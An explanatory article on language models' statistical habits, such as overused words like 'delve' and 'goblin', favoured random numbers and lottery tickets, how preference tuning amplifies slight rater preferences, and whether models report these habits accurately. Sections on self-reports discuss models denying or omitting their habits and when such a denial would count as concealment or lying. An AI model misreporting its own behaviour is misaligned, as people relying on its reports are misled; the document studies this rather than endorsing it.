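# Statistical habits that language models do not report: favoured words, numbers, story elements, positions and stereotypes

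## What counts as a statistical habit, and what would it take to report one?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Training leaves the models with tendencies that nobody deliberately programmed. A model may overuse certain words, give the same number whenever a user asks for a random one, or prefer whichever of two answers comes first. If a user asks the model about its tendencies, the reply may or may not match its behaviour. Checking whether it does requires a way to measure the tendency and a clear idea of what a correct report of it would contain.

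### One answer is one draw

Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word, a part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark). The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it picks a token that ends the answer. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The user reads one answer drawn from the distribution over all possible answers. For a fixed prompt with no earlier conversation, there is exactly one such distribution, and Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, builds a method for measuring number choice on that fact. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, write the same idea as a policy, π(a|s), the probability of the next word *a* given the text *s* so far.

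Suppose a user opens a fresh chat, asks for a random whole number from 1 to 10, and gets 7. That answer is not suspicious, since a fair ten-sided die also lands on 7 one time in ten. The user then repeats the request in 100 fresh chats and gets 7 in 80 of them. A fair die would give about 10 sevens, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3, so 80 is more than 23 standard deviations above the expected count, and luck does not explain it. Luck could easily explain a count of 13. To distinguish a true rate of 13% from 10% by three standard deviations, the user would need around 900 chats. When the user asks the model about its choices, it replies that every number from 1 to 10 is equally likely.

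The chats have to be fresh because in a long conversation the model's earlier answers are part of its prompt, and a different prompt means a different distribution. A tally from one procedure therefore may not hold for another. *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) separates resetting the context before each of 30 requests from repeating the question over 30 turns of the same conversation. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) similarly distinguishes independent requests from a single request for a whole batch of numbers.

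Software settings also affect how the model's probabilities become text on the screen. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, and other settings remove unlikely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so a model that gave 7 a probability of 0.11, and each other number slightly less, would return 7 in every chat. Ansari avoids this problem by computing each number's probability from the model's token probabilities, which requires access that an ordinary chat window does not offer. *D-Models and E-Models* (2026) gives separate names to the distribution the task asks for, the distribution in the model's token probabilities, and the distribution of the results. For the invented model, the first is 10% for each number, the third has 80% on 7, and the user cannot see the second directly.

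### Base models and post-training

A model gets its probabilities in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which tends to continue a document rather than answer a question. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert compares how two models continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies the name and then runs on into loosely related web text, while Tülu 3 405B, which has had post-training, gives the name and the dates in office and stops. Lambert divides post-training into three methods. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example answers. Preference tuning raises the probability of answers that people prefer, often using a second model, called a reward model,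 to score answers. A slight bias in the scores can become a strong tendency in the outputs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check.

Some developers, such as the *Olmo 3* (2025) project, publish a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from each stage. Researchers can then give every checkpoint the same request and see where a tendency first appears or grows. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) applies this method to 13 checkpoints from the Olmo 3 family, all descended from one base model. The base model is a useful comparison but not a neutral one, because it learned from web text, which also favours certain words and numbers.

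### A departure from what?

A statistical habit is a tendency, visible across many samples of a model's outputs, to depart from a stated reference. If a model answers 7 in 80 of 100 chats, we need a reference to tell whether that is a habit. Vo and colleagues ask models about digits in several wordings, and the appropriate reference depends on the wording. A model asked "Which digit between 0 and 9 do you prefer?" is free to answer 7 every time. When asked to "Generate a random digit between 0 and 9", it should be equally likely to give any of the ten digits. When asked which digit is the only even prime, it should always answer 2. Vo and colleagues define bias as choosing one answer more often than others that are equally valid, which fits these cases.

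For random numbers, then, the usual reference is uniform choice, and Ansari measures the departure as total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |P(n) − 1/N|

Here P(n) is the share of answers that fall on the number n, and N is how many numbers are allowed. Suppose that in the invented tally none of the other nine numbers came up more than ten times. The 7 is then 70 percentage points above its fair share and the other numbers are together 70 points below theirs, so the distance is 0.70. This means 70% of the answers would have to move to other numbers to make the tally even. A distance of zero means the tally is uniform, and the maximum with ten numbers is 0.90. The same tally could look less skewed against another reference. If people asked for a random number also leaned towards 7, the model's answers would be closer to theirs than to an even spread, and anyone using the model to imitate survey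 respondents might care more about that comparison.

For words, the reference is human text rather than uniform choice, since nobody expects "the" and "tapestry" to turn up equally often. *Antislop* (2025), for example, counts words as over-represented relative to a human baseline. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". They warn that raw frequency cannot establish one, and they ask for a baseline with a similar purpose and audience. A technical manual has to repeat its terms, and a reassuring phrase may suit a reply to someone's bad news. If a model put "whispered" into every short story, the word would look over-represented compared with newspaper reports, but perhaps not compared with romantic fiction.

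Judgments need a different reference. Developers often use a language model to compare two answers (an LLM judge), and its verdict should depend on what the answers contain, not on their order. Researchers check this by asking for the comparison in both orders. A judge that prefers one answer will pick it both times, while a judge that prefers a position will pick whichever answer is there (*The Format is the Filter*, 2026). This reference is more practical than human text because it needs no outside data and nobody has to know which answer is better.

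### Four ways to report a habit

A self-report is what a model says about its own tendencies when asked. Quite different kinds of questions can prompt one, and a model might answer some kinds well and others badly.

The simplest way to seek a report is to ask the model a general question about itself, such as whether it favours any number when a user asks for a random one. The answer is hard to score, because a reply like "I may have some biases" is consistent with any tally of any model's outputs.

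Alternatively, the user can ask about a single choice, such as why the model just picked 7. The habit may also come up unprompted in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have asked whether such reasoning traces count as self-reports at all. In either place, the model reports the habit if it cites the habit as a reason for the choice. This standard is demanding because the model has produced only one number in this chat and cannot see the many other chats that would reveal its pull towards 7. An unverbalized factor is something that changes a decision but that the model never cites in its reasoning or explanation.

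Asking the model to predict its own frequencies avoids the vagueness of the general question, because the researcher can compare the predicted figures with measured ones. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, do this across many situations and score the predictions in more than one way. A correlation shows whether the model ranks the situations correctly, while the average signed error shows whether it understates or overstates its rates. Naphade and colleagues forbid written reasoning in tasks of this kind, since a model that could write out a trial answer might copy its prediction from that answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, treat describing a distribution and sampling from it as separate tasks, and predicting its own answers requires a model only to describe one. *Emergent Introspective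 Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) would call a correct prediction "self-modeling" and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

Finally, a researcher can show the model some text and ask it to recognise the habit there. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asks a closely related question in two forms, whether the model wrote the text and which of ten models wrote it. The model has no memory of its other chats, so *AwarenessBench* (2026) describes the task as attributing authorship from regularities in the text, without recall. A model can still recognise a habit without recognising the author, or the reverse. Any competent reader can count the sevens in a list, so the count is a self-report only if the model identifies the surplus as its own.

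### How a report goes wrong

Reports can fail in several ways. In a denial, the model states that the habit does not exist. In an omission, it describes its behaviour or its reasons without mentioning the habit. In a generic answer, it describes AI systems in general but makes no claim about itself. A report can also acknowledge a habit but get its direction or size wrong.

The table applies this to the invented model that answers "7" in 80 of 100 fresh chats. The replies in the table are also invented.

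| Way of reporting | Question | A successful report | Some failed reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question | Do you favour any number from 1 to 10? | Yes, 7, by a wide margin | All ten are equally likely (denial); AI systems can have biases (generic answer) |
| Reason for one choice | Why did you give 7? | This request usually leads me to 7 | I wanted a number in the upper half (omission) |
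| Predicted frequency | In how many of 100 fresh chats would you give 7? | About 80 | About 20 (right direction, wrong size); hardly ever, because 7 is too obvious (wrong direction) |
| Recognition | One list of 100 numbers is yours and one comes from a fair die. Which is yours, and how can you tell? | The list full of sevens, because I favour 7 | The even list, because I choose evenly (denial) |

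The model actually replied that every number is equally likely, which is a denial. That reply also implies a forecast of 10 sevens in 100 chats, which gives a signed error of minus 70 percentage points.

Even a report in the successful column may not show self-knowledge. If the web contains many remarks about chatbots and the number 7, a model that has learned from them could answer "7, by a wide margin" without knowing anything about itself in particular. Blandfort and Pawar guard against this by asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If the general answer predicts a model's behaviour as well as the personal one does, the personal answer is no evidence of self-knowledge. An unusual habit would be a better test, because a model that gave the number 4 in 80 chats, and reported it, could not have relied on what people write about other chatbots and the number 7. The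 wording of a question can also give the answer away, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require that a system cannot solve a test of introspection from cues in the input. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) expects an introspective report to rest on the model's internal activity at the time. A correct answer is useful to someone who only wants to know what number will come back, wherever the answer came from, but its source matters when people rely on a model's reports about behaviour that nobody has measured.

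### Inability, concealment, or neither

The invented model's denial does not by itself prove that the model has no information about its habit, or that it is hiding the habit.

On the first reading, the mistake is what Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call "auxiliary oversight". This is the assumption that a failed test always shows a missing competence, when something incidental may have caused the failure, as when a student who knows the material fails an exam because of nerves. For example, a researcher can ask a model which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two. Only the first method requires the model to make an explicit judgment about language. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language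 models* (2023) suggests drawing the line between competence and performance here, between the information in a model's probabilities and its behaviour when prompted. A question about number habits adds a similar demand, so another wording, or a request for a forecast, might reveal competence that the general question did not.

The statement "Every number is equally likely" may also be a description of the task rather than of the model's behaviour. It is false of the model's results, but it accurately describes what a random choice requires. A user may mistake that definition for an account of how the model picked its number.

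Showing that a model conceals a habit takes even more evidence. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) count a statement as a lie when it differs from what the model believes and is meant to make someone else believe it. They treat a model's answer as its belief if the model gives it consistently when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood. If the invented model also answers "equally likely" to neutral questions, its statement matches its belief and is inaccurate but not dishonest. It would be suspicious if a model answered "7, about 80 times in 100" to several neutral questions and then "equally likely" in a setting where admitting the habit would put it at a disadvantage. Even then, the intent would be partly an assumption, because Ren and colleagues build a motive to mislead into their scenarios and do not check for it separately.

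## Why do models overuse certain words and phrases?

To measure overuse, linguists usually count a word's occurrences per million words in model text and in comparable human text, then divide the model rate by the human rate. Counting per million lets them compare collections of different sizes. The ratio is unreliable for rare words. If a word occurs only once in the human text, one more occurrence would halve the ratio.

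Wu and colleagues also suggest reporting the share of a model's responses that contain a phrase at least once, and the share in which an annotator judges at least one use unnecessary. They want researchers to report response length too, because a model that writes longer answers has more chances to use any phrase.

The human text used for comparison also has to predate the widespread use of chatbots, because many people now write with a chatbot's help and their writing contains some of the words that models overuse. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate by Kobak and colleagues that language models processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024. A baseline from 2020 largely avoids this problem.

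### "Delve" and twenty other words

In the spring of 2024, people on social media pointed out that "delve" and a few other words had become strikingly common in scientific abstracts. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for words that were more frequent in 2024 than in 2020. About 7,300 words showed a statistically significant increase. Some increases, such as that of "omicron", had an obvious explanation, so they worked down from the largest increases until they had 50 words whose rise no scientific advance or world event explained.

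A sudden rise in a word's use is not enough to show that ChatGPT caused it. "Mash", for instance, became ten times as common, but ChatGPT is not known to overuse it. Juzek and Ward therefore had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write a new abstract from each summary, so that they could compare human and model versions of the same material. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in the model's versions. These 21, which Juzek and Ward call the focal words, include "delves", "underscores", "surpasses" and "intricate".

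Juzek and Ward found that the focal words were far rarer in preprint abstracts, news, Wikipedia and other likely sources of ChatGPT's pretraining text than in ChatGPT's abstracts. This suggests that ChatGPT does not simply repeat the word frequencies of its pretraining text, though OpenAI has not published that text. Juzek and Ward also found no support for a popular alternative explanation, that AI companies hire raters in countries such as Nigeria, where "delve" might be more common in everyday English. However, they tested this on a collection of national varieties of English that has only about a million words for most varieties, which is not much for studying uncommon words.

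To test whether the network's architecture was responsible, Juzek and Ward compared the Base and Chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. The two share an architecture, but only Chat has had fine-tuning and training on human feedback. Juzek and Ward measured how unpredictable the human and ChatGPT abstracts were to each version, with lower scores meaning more predictable text. Base scored 1.616 on the human abstracts and 1.633 on ChatGPT's, so the two sets were about equally predictable to it. Chat scored 1.051 on the human abstracts and 0.886 on ChatGPT's, so ChatGPT's were more predictable to it. This suggests that post-training, not architecture, moves a model towards ChatGPT's style. It does not show that the focal words are responsible, because, as Juzek and Ward acknowledge, ChatGPT's abstracts also differ from human ones in other ways.

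Human feedback was now the most likely explanation. Juzek and Ward asked online participants to choose between abstracts with and without focal words, but the results were inconclusive. Participants seemed wary of abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because the word was already known as a sign of AI writing.

### Do raters prefer text with these words?

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, returned to the question with an experiment that imitated how companies collect preferences. To find words that post-training might have promoted, they first had Llama 3.2-3B Base and its post-trained counterpart, Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, continue the first halves of 9,853 abstracts. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of those were also significantly more frequent than in the human-written second halves.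 The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 occurrences per million words. "Nuanced" had the largest relative increase, from 0.6 to 51.4, but the lower figure represents only one or two occurrences in about two million words.

For the experiment, Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. Juzek and Ward removed versions that were too long or too short, or that contained any of the 21 focal words, which participants might have recognised. They scored the rest by how many of the promoted words each contained, giving more weight to words with a larger increase, and selected 30 pairs of a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of the same abstract. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because companies often hire raters there. Each participant compared 20 of the pairs, with the left and right positions shuffled.

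Almost half of the participants failed the quality checks, which left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more of the promoted words in 52.4% of these.

The paper calls this preference highly significant, but the evidence is weaker. The main test treats every rating as independent, though each person contributed up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between pairs, and the paper reports that its estimate of 0.524 is significantly above zero. However, the estimate should be compared with 0.5, an even split. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, which puts the estimate only about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, below the usual threshold of about two.

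Participants seemed to dislike "nuanced", the word that had increased most. When the high-scoring version contained it, they chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to participants, as "delve" had in the earlier study, and say that more data is needed. If it did, people who rated answers before these words became notorious might have reacted differently.

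Comparing the two Llama models does not isolate preference tuning either, because the Instruct model also had instruction tuning. Juzek and Ward still consider human feedback the most plausible cause, and Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, also think the evidence so far points to the preference stage.

### How a small preference can become a large habit

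"Underscore" became 29 times as common. The mathematics of preference tuning suggests how a preference as slight as 52.4%, if it is real, could have caused such a large increase.

Preference tuning tries to raise the reward of a model's answers without moving the model too far from its starting point. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, and let r(y) be the reward for that answer. The aim is to find new probabilities p(y) that maximise

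Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/p₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets the price of moving, so a large β holds the model close to its starting point. To find the maximum, we differentiate with respect to each p(y), include a constant λ that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, and set the result to zero:

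r(y) − β ln[p(y)/p₀(y)] − β − λ = 0

Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z collects the constants and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best new probability is thus proportional to the old one times exp(r/β). If we compare two wordings, a and b, then Z cancels:

p(a)/p(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) × exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

The amplification comes from dividing the reward gap by a small β inside an exponential. Suppose a model choosing between "delve into" and "examine" initially picks "delve into" 1% of the time, and "delve into" earns 0.2 more reward. With β = 0.05, the exponential is exp(0.2/0.05) = exp(4), or about 55, so the odds of "delve into" rise from 1:99 to about 55:99, a probability of about 36%.

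A weak preference is enough to produce a gap of 0.2. Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that raters choose a over b with probability 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is r(a) − r(b). On that assumption, raters who choose "delve into" 55% of the time produce a gap of 0.2. The table shows the results for some other preferences, each starting from a share of 1%.

| Raters choose the wording | Reward gap | Final share if β = 0.1 | Final share if β = 0.05 |
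|---|---|---|---|
| 52.4% of the time | 0.10 | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| 55.0% of the time | 0.20 | 6.9% | 36% |
| 57.4% of the time | 0.30 | 17% | 80% |

The preference in the first row comes from the 2025 experiment, where the two abstracts in a pair differed in many words at once, so the preference for any one word would probably be smaller. The formula also describes an optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. A reward model may exaggerate raters' preferences or miss them altogether. Meta trained Llama 3 with direct preference optimisation, which has the same optimum but uses no separate reward model. The calculation shows that slight preferences could be enough to make a model overuse a word. Checking whether they did would require the preference data or the rewards, which developers rarely publish.

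### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

When OpenAI's models began mentioning mythical creatures unusually often, the company could examine the rewards it had used to train them. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI traced the habit.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. The check found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The overall numbers did not look alarming, and the company did not investigate further for a few months.

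With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed many more mentions of creatures. This time OpenAI found that the mentions clustered in chats with the "Nerdy" personality, a style users could select. Its system prompt (the instructions given to the model before the user's message) asked for a "playful and wise AI mentor" who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of the word as the average response elsewhere in ChatGPT.

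The system prompt could explain some of this, but the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the playful Nerdy personality stood out. Without OpenAI realising it, this reward had given higher scores to outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

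This did not explain the third of goblin mentions that occurred in chats without the Nerdy personality. The formula for the optimum applies to each prompt separately, so on its own it predicts no change where no reward favours goblins. But the model uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so training that changes them for Nerdy chats can change other chats too. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

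OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. A model that has learned to mention goblins produces more text about them, and developers may reuse some of that text as example answers in supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model still more likely to mention goblins. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". On further investigation, it identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The worked example with "delve into" illustrates how quickly repeated training could strengthen a habit. If a second round started from the model with a 36% share and used the same reward and β, the odds would grow by another factor of 55 and the share would reach about 97%.

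OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the developer prompt, the text that Codex sends to the model before the user's request. The instruction discourages the words in Codex but does not change the model's weights. For users who want to keep the creature words, OpenAI published a command that deletes every line containing "goblins" from the developer prompt before Codex starts.

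This account of a verbal tic is unusually complete because it connects the words to a particular reward, but it is also a company's report on its own product. The claim that the habit transferred to responses without the Nerdy prompt is less certain than the rest. Something other than the Nerdy reward could have increased mentions of goblins both with and without the prompt, and OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" a transfer. Repeating the training without that reward, to see whether goblins still spread, would be a more direct test.

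People noticed the goblins at every stage, first a safety researcher, then users and employees. OpenAI found the cause by auditing chats and rewards. Codex helped with the comparison after people had chosen which words to look for, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention any model reporting the habit.

Outsiders who want to explain a tic do not have this kind of data. Users of Anthropic's Claude often complain that it overuses "genuinely", and some of them blame Claude's constitution, a document describing the values and character Anthropic wants it to have. "Genuine" and "genuinely" appear in it dozens of times, and one conjecture is that training that rewarded answers in keeping with the document might have rewarded its vocabulary too. But if a model helped to write the constitution, the model's habit could instead explain why the words are so frequent there. Some users also remember noticing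 the word before Anthropic published the constitution, although the company could have used the text in training before then. Comparing the rewards for similar answers with and without "genuinely" would be a much better test than counting the word in the document.

### Shared favourites and individual styles

Goblins were a problem for one company, but models from many developers share some favourite words. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to "pick a word -- any word", four times each, with no system prompt. "Serendipity" made up 41% of the answers. Models from different companies also reuse story names such as Elara. Similar training text, similar preferences among raters, and training on one another's outputs could each produce this agreement, and counting answers is not enough to determine which of them is responsible.

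Models are still easy to tell apart by their writing. Sun, Yin and colleagues, in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on text from five chat models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini. It identified which of the five had written a new text 97.1% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing. An explanation of overuse therefore has to include both causes that developers share and accidents in one company's training, such as the Nerdy reward.

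*The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models* (April 2026) compared eight frontier models in English and Chinese and appeared to show which have the most verbal tics. It combined several measures into a single Verbal Tic Index and reported support from an evaluation with 120 people. The authors chose the index's weights (0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2) by trying values from 0.1 to 0.4 for each and keeping the combination that scored best on a chosen target, rather than deriving them from a theory of what makes a tic annoying. Weights chosen this way fit the data used to choose them. If the target was agreement with the human raters, the same ratings could not also serve as independent evidence that the index works. A fair test would need ratings that were not used to choose the weights.

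The paper has since changed completely. The version dated 1 October 2026 is a literature review, and Wu and colleagues say they collected no new model responses and recruited no participants for it. They describe their proposed measures as a protocol for future work "rather than a validated composite index". The April scores are therefore a poor basis for ranking models, and Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of the newest ones.

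Researchers making a new ranking would also have to record exactly when they collected the responses. Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it, under the same name, with a version meant to repeat itself less. Researchers who tested MiMo-V2.6-Pro on both dates could have recorded two different models as one.

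## Why do models asked for a random number keep giving the same few?

Models favour certain numbers as well as certain words. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of the calls, compared with the 1% expected from a fair choice. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of the calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. GPT-5.4 was much less predictable. It gave its most common answer, 73, 11% of the time and produced 59 different numbers, compared with about 87 expected from 200 fair draws.

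Newer models repeat themselves on lottery numbers too. Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, asked six commercial systems for six different numbers from 1 to 49, 200 times each. There are almost 14 million possible tickets, so 200 fair draws would have about a 1 in 700 chance of containing a repeat. GPT-5.6 Luna gave eight different tickets, and half of its answers were 7, 14, 22, 31, 38, 46. Each system's most common ticket made up between 22.5% and 68% of its answers. The prompt's wording also affected how often Grok 4.5 repeated itself. Its most common ticket made up 8% of its answers to a plain request for random numbers and 72% when the prompt called them lottery numbers.

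Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of AI systems' answers, and did not check whether the providers returned stored answers to repeated prompts. Even without stored answers, a tally reflects both the model's own probabilities and the software settings.

### Calculating the probability of every number

Ansari's calculation from token probabilities separates the two, for models with published weights. The prompt asks for a random integer between 1 and N and nothing else. The probability of the answer n is then

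P(n) = Σ [probability of writing the tokens of n] × [probability of stopping there]

where the sum covers the different ways of spelling n. Suppose a tokeniser splits numbers into digits, and a model starts its answer with "1" 30% of the time. After "1" it stops 10% of the time and writes "7" 60% of the time, and after "17" it stops 95% of the time. The answer 1 has a probability of 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, and the answer 17 has a probability of 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.171. Without the stopping term, the figure for 1 would include every answer from 10 to 19.

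Many tokenisers have separate tokens for "17" with and without a space in front, so Ansari scores both spellings and adds their probabilities. A model may also reply with something other than a number, such as "Sure", so the last step is to divide each P(n) by the total for all the allowed numbers. If that total is 0.90 in the example, 17's share of the valid answers is 0.171/0.90 = 0.19.

These figures have no sampling error, although they leave out unusual spellings. To check the calculation, Ansari drew 5,000 answers from one small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model's most likely number had a share of 57.9% in the calculation and 58.7% in the sample. Ansari did not repeat this check on the other models.

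The study covers 18 lines of open-weight models and five ranges, with N set to 5, 10, 20, 30 and 100. In 15 of the lines, both the base model and the developer's tuned version gave usable answers. Since a base model tends to continue a document, Ansari showed it two example requests with answers and let it continue the pattern. Ansari began the tuned model's reply with "Answer: " so that both versions had to produce a number at the same point.

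### From nearly even to nearly certain

The largest change was in Google's gemma-3-4b. With 30 numbers to choose from, an even spread would give each one 3.3%. The base model gave 17 a probability of 3.1%, and its most likely answer was 5, at 6.0%. Making its distribution even would mean moving 13.5% of the probability (a total variation distance of 0.135).

The tuned version gave 17 a probability of 99.96%. Only 17 was above its even share of 1/30, so the distance from an even distribution was the surplus on 17, or 0.9996 − 0.0333 = 0.966. A model that always gave the same number would have the greatest possible distance, 1 − 1/30 = 0.967.

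At N = 30, tuning moved all 15 models further from an even spread. The smallest change was in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260. The 15 results are not fully independent, because eight of the models belong to the Qwen family and probably share much of their training.

Ansari also tested how much of the unevenness comes from the software that draws tokens from the models' probabilities. A common setting, called top-p, discards the least likely tokens before each draw. Setting top-p to 0.95 typically increased the distance by 0.035, and never by more than 0.082, so most of the unevenness was already in the probabilities.

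### Which numbers the models favour

Tuning made the models more predictable but did not give them all the same favourite number. Ansari tested most tuned models both with and without the "Answer: " opening, so there are 33 tuned cases to compare with 16 base models.

| Range | Most common favourite, tuned | Most common favourite, base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 (30 of 33 cases) | 3 (13 of 16 models) |
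| 1 to 10 | 7 (28 of 33) | 7 (11 of 16) |
| 1 to 20 | 14 (12 of 33) | 15 (5 of 16) |
| 1 to 30 | 17 (14 of 33) | 17 (6 of 16) |
| 1 to 100 | 42 (13 of 33) | 50 (4 of 16) |

In the larger ranges, a base model's favourite number was a poor predictor of its tuned version's choice. Qwen3-1.7B's base version favoured 17, with a probability of 17.8%. After tuning, the probability of 17 fell to 0.04% and that of 15 rose to 99.3%.

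The models were more alike in the numbers they avoided. Base models gave the endpoints, 1 and N, only 0.30 to 0.60 times as often as they gave the numbers in between, on average, and tuned models almost never gave them. The difference between base and tuned models was larger for round numbers. In the range up to 100, base models typically gave multiples of 10 (excluding 100) 92% as often as they would if every number were equally likely, while the figure for tuned models rounds to zero. For multiples of 5 that are not multiples of 10, the figure fell from 110% to 16%. Ansari concludes that tuning strengthened an existing avoidance of endpoints and introduced an avoidance of round numbers.

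These ratios probably exaggerate the avoidance, because a model that nearly always answers 17 rarely gives any other number, round or not. The favourites are better evidence. In the range up to 20, if favourites were random, 1, 10 or 20 would be the favourite in about five of the 33 tuned cases, but this happened in one case at most.

### Do people choose the same way?

Ansari compares the models with people in a 1976 study by the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka, who asked passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Across this study and earlier surveys, 28.4% of 1,770 people said 7. Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people choose 7 because they want a number that seems spontaneous, and so rule out the endpoints 0 and 1, perhaps the midpoint 5, even numbers and multiples of 3.

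Tuned models also avoid endpoints, and in the range up to 10 they have the same favourite. They clearly prefer odd numbers only in the range up to 100, where an odd number typically had about twice the probability of an even one after Ansari excluded the endpoints, the multiples of 5 and each model's favourite. The models showed almost no sign of avoiding midpoints, and in the range up to 5 their usual favourite was the midpoint, 3.

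People may also avoid round numbers, which Kubovy and Psotka's explanation does not cover. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) cites a YouTube channel's informal survey of 200,000 people, in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices between 1 and 100. The respondents were not a representative sample, but the result fits what Ansari found in tuned models.

People as a group are far less predictable than many models. GPT-4o answered 7 in 97% of Jang and colleagues' requests for a number from 1 to 10. However, each person in a survey answers only once, so surveys cannot show how often one person would repeat an answer if they forgot having given it.

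Ansari suggests that models may pick up human number habits from post-training data. The paper says nobody can test this because the data is not public for any of the models studied, but Jang and colleagues describe the full training pipeline of one of them, OLMo-2, as released. Researchers could search OLMo-2's post-training examples for requests for random numbers and see which answers were given.

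### Larger models, other languages and written reasoning

Ansari tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters, and switched off the reasoning that Qwen3 models normally write before they answer. The results may not apply to the much larger models most people use. Jang and colleagues found strong favourites in several of those larger models, but the models did not always avoid the same numbers as Ansari's. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, DeepSeek-V3.2 most often answered 1, doing so in a third of the calls.

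Making a model larger does not seem to remove the habit by itself. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. They drew 1,500 numbers between 0 and 10 from each. The base models gave 7 more often than any other number, and the tuned models gave it far more often still. At every stage of tuning they tested, the 70-billion-parameter model spread its answers less evenly than the 8-billion-parameter model.

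When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in one reply, the overall frequencies became more even, but tuned models rarely repeated a number within a list and most often gave lists with no repeats. With 11 numbers to choose from, ten fair draws produce such a list only about once in 650 times. The base models repeated numbers about as often as a fair process would.

The prompt's language can also change the favourite number. Coronado-Blázquez sent 75,600 requests to six models in seven languages, at six temperatures. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, Gemini 2.0 at its highest temperature always answered 7 in English, but gave that answer only 34% of the time in Japanese. Llama 3.1 most often answered 8 in Chinese and Russian. This may be because the models learned different number habits from text in different languages, but an experiment that changes only the prompt cannot confirm it.

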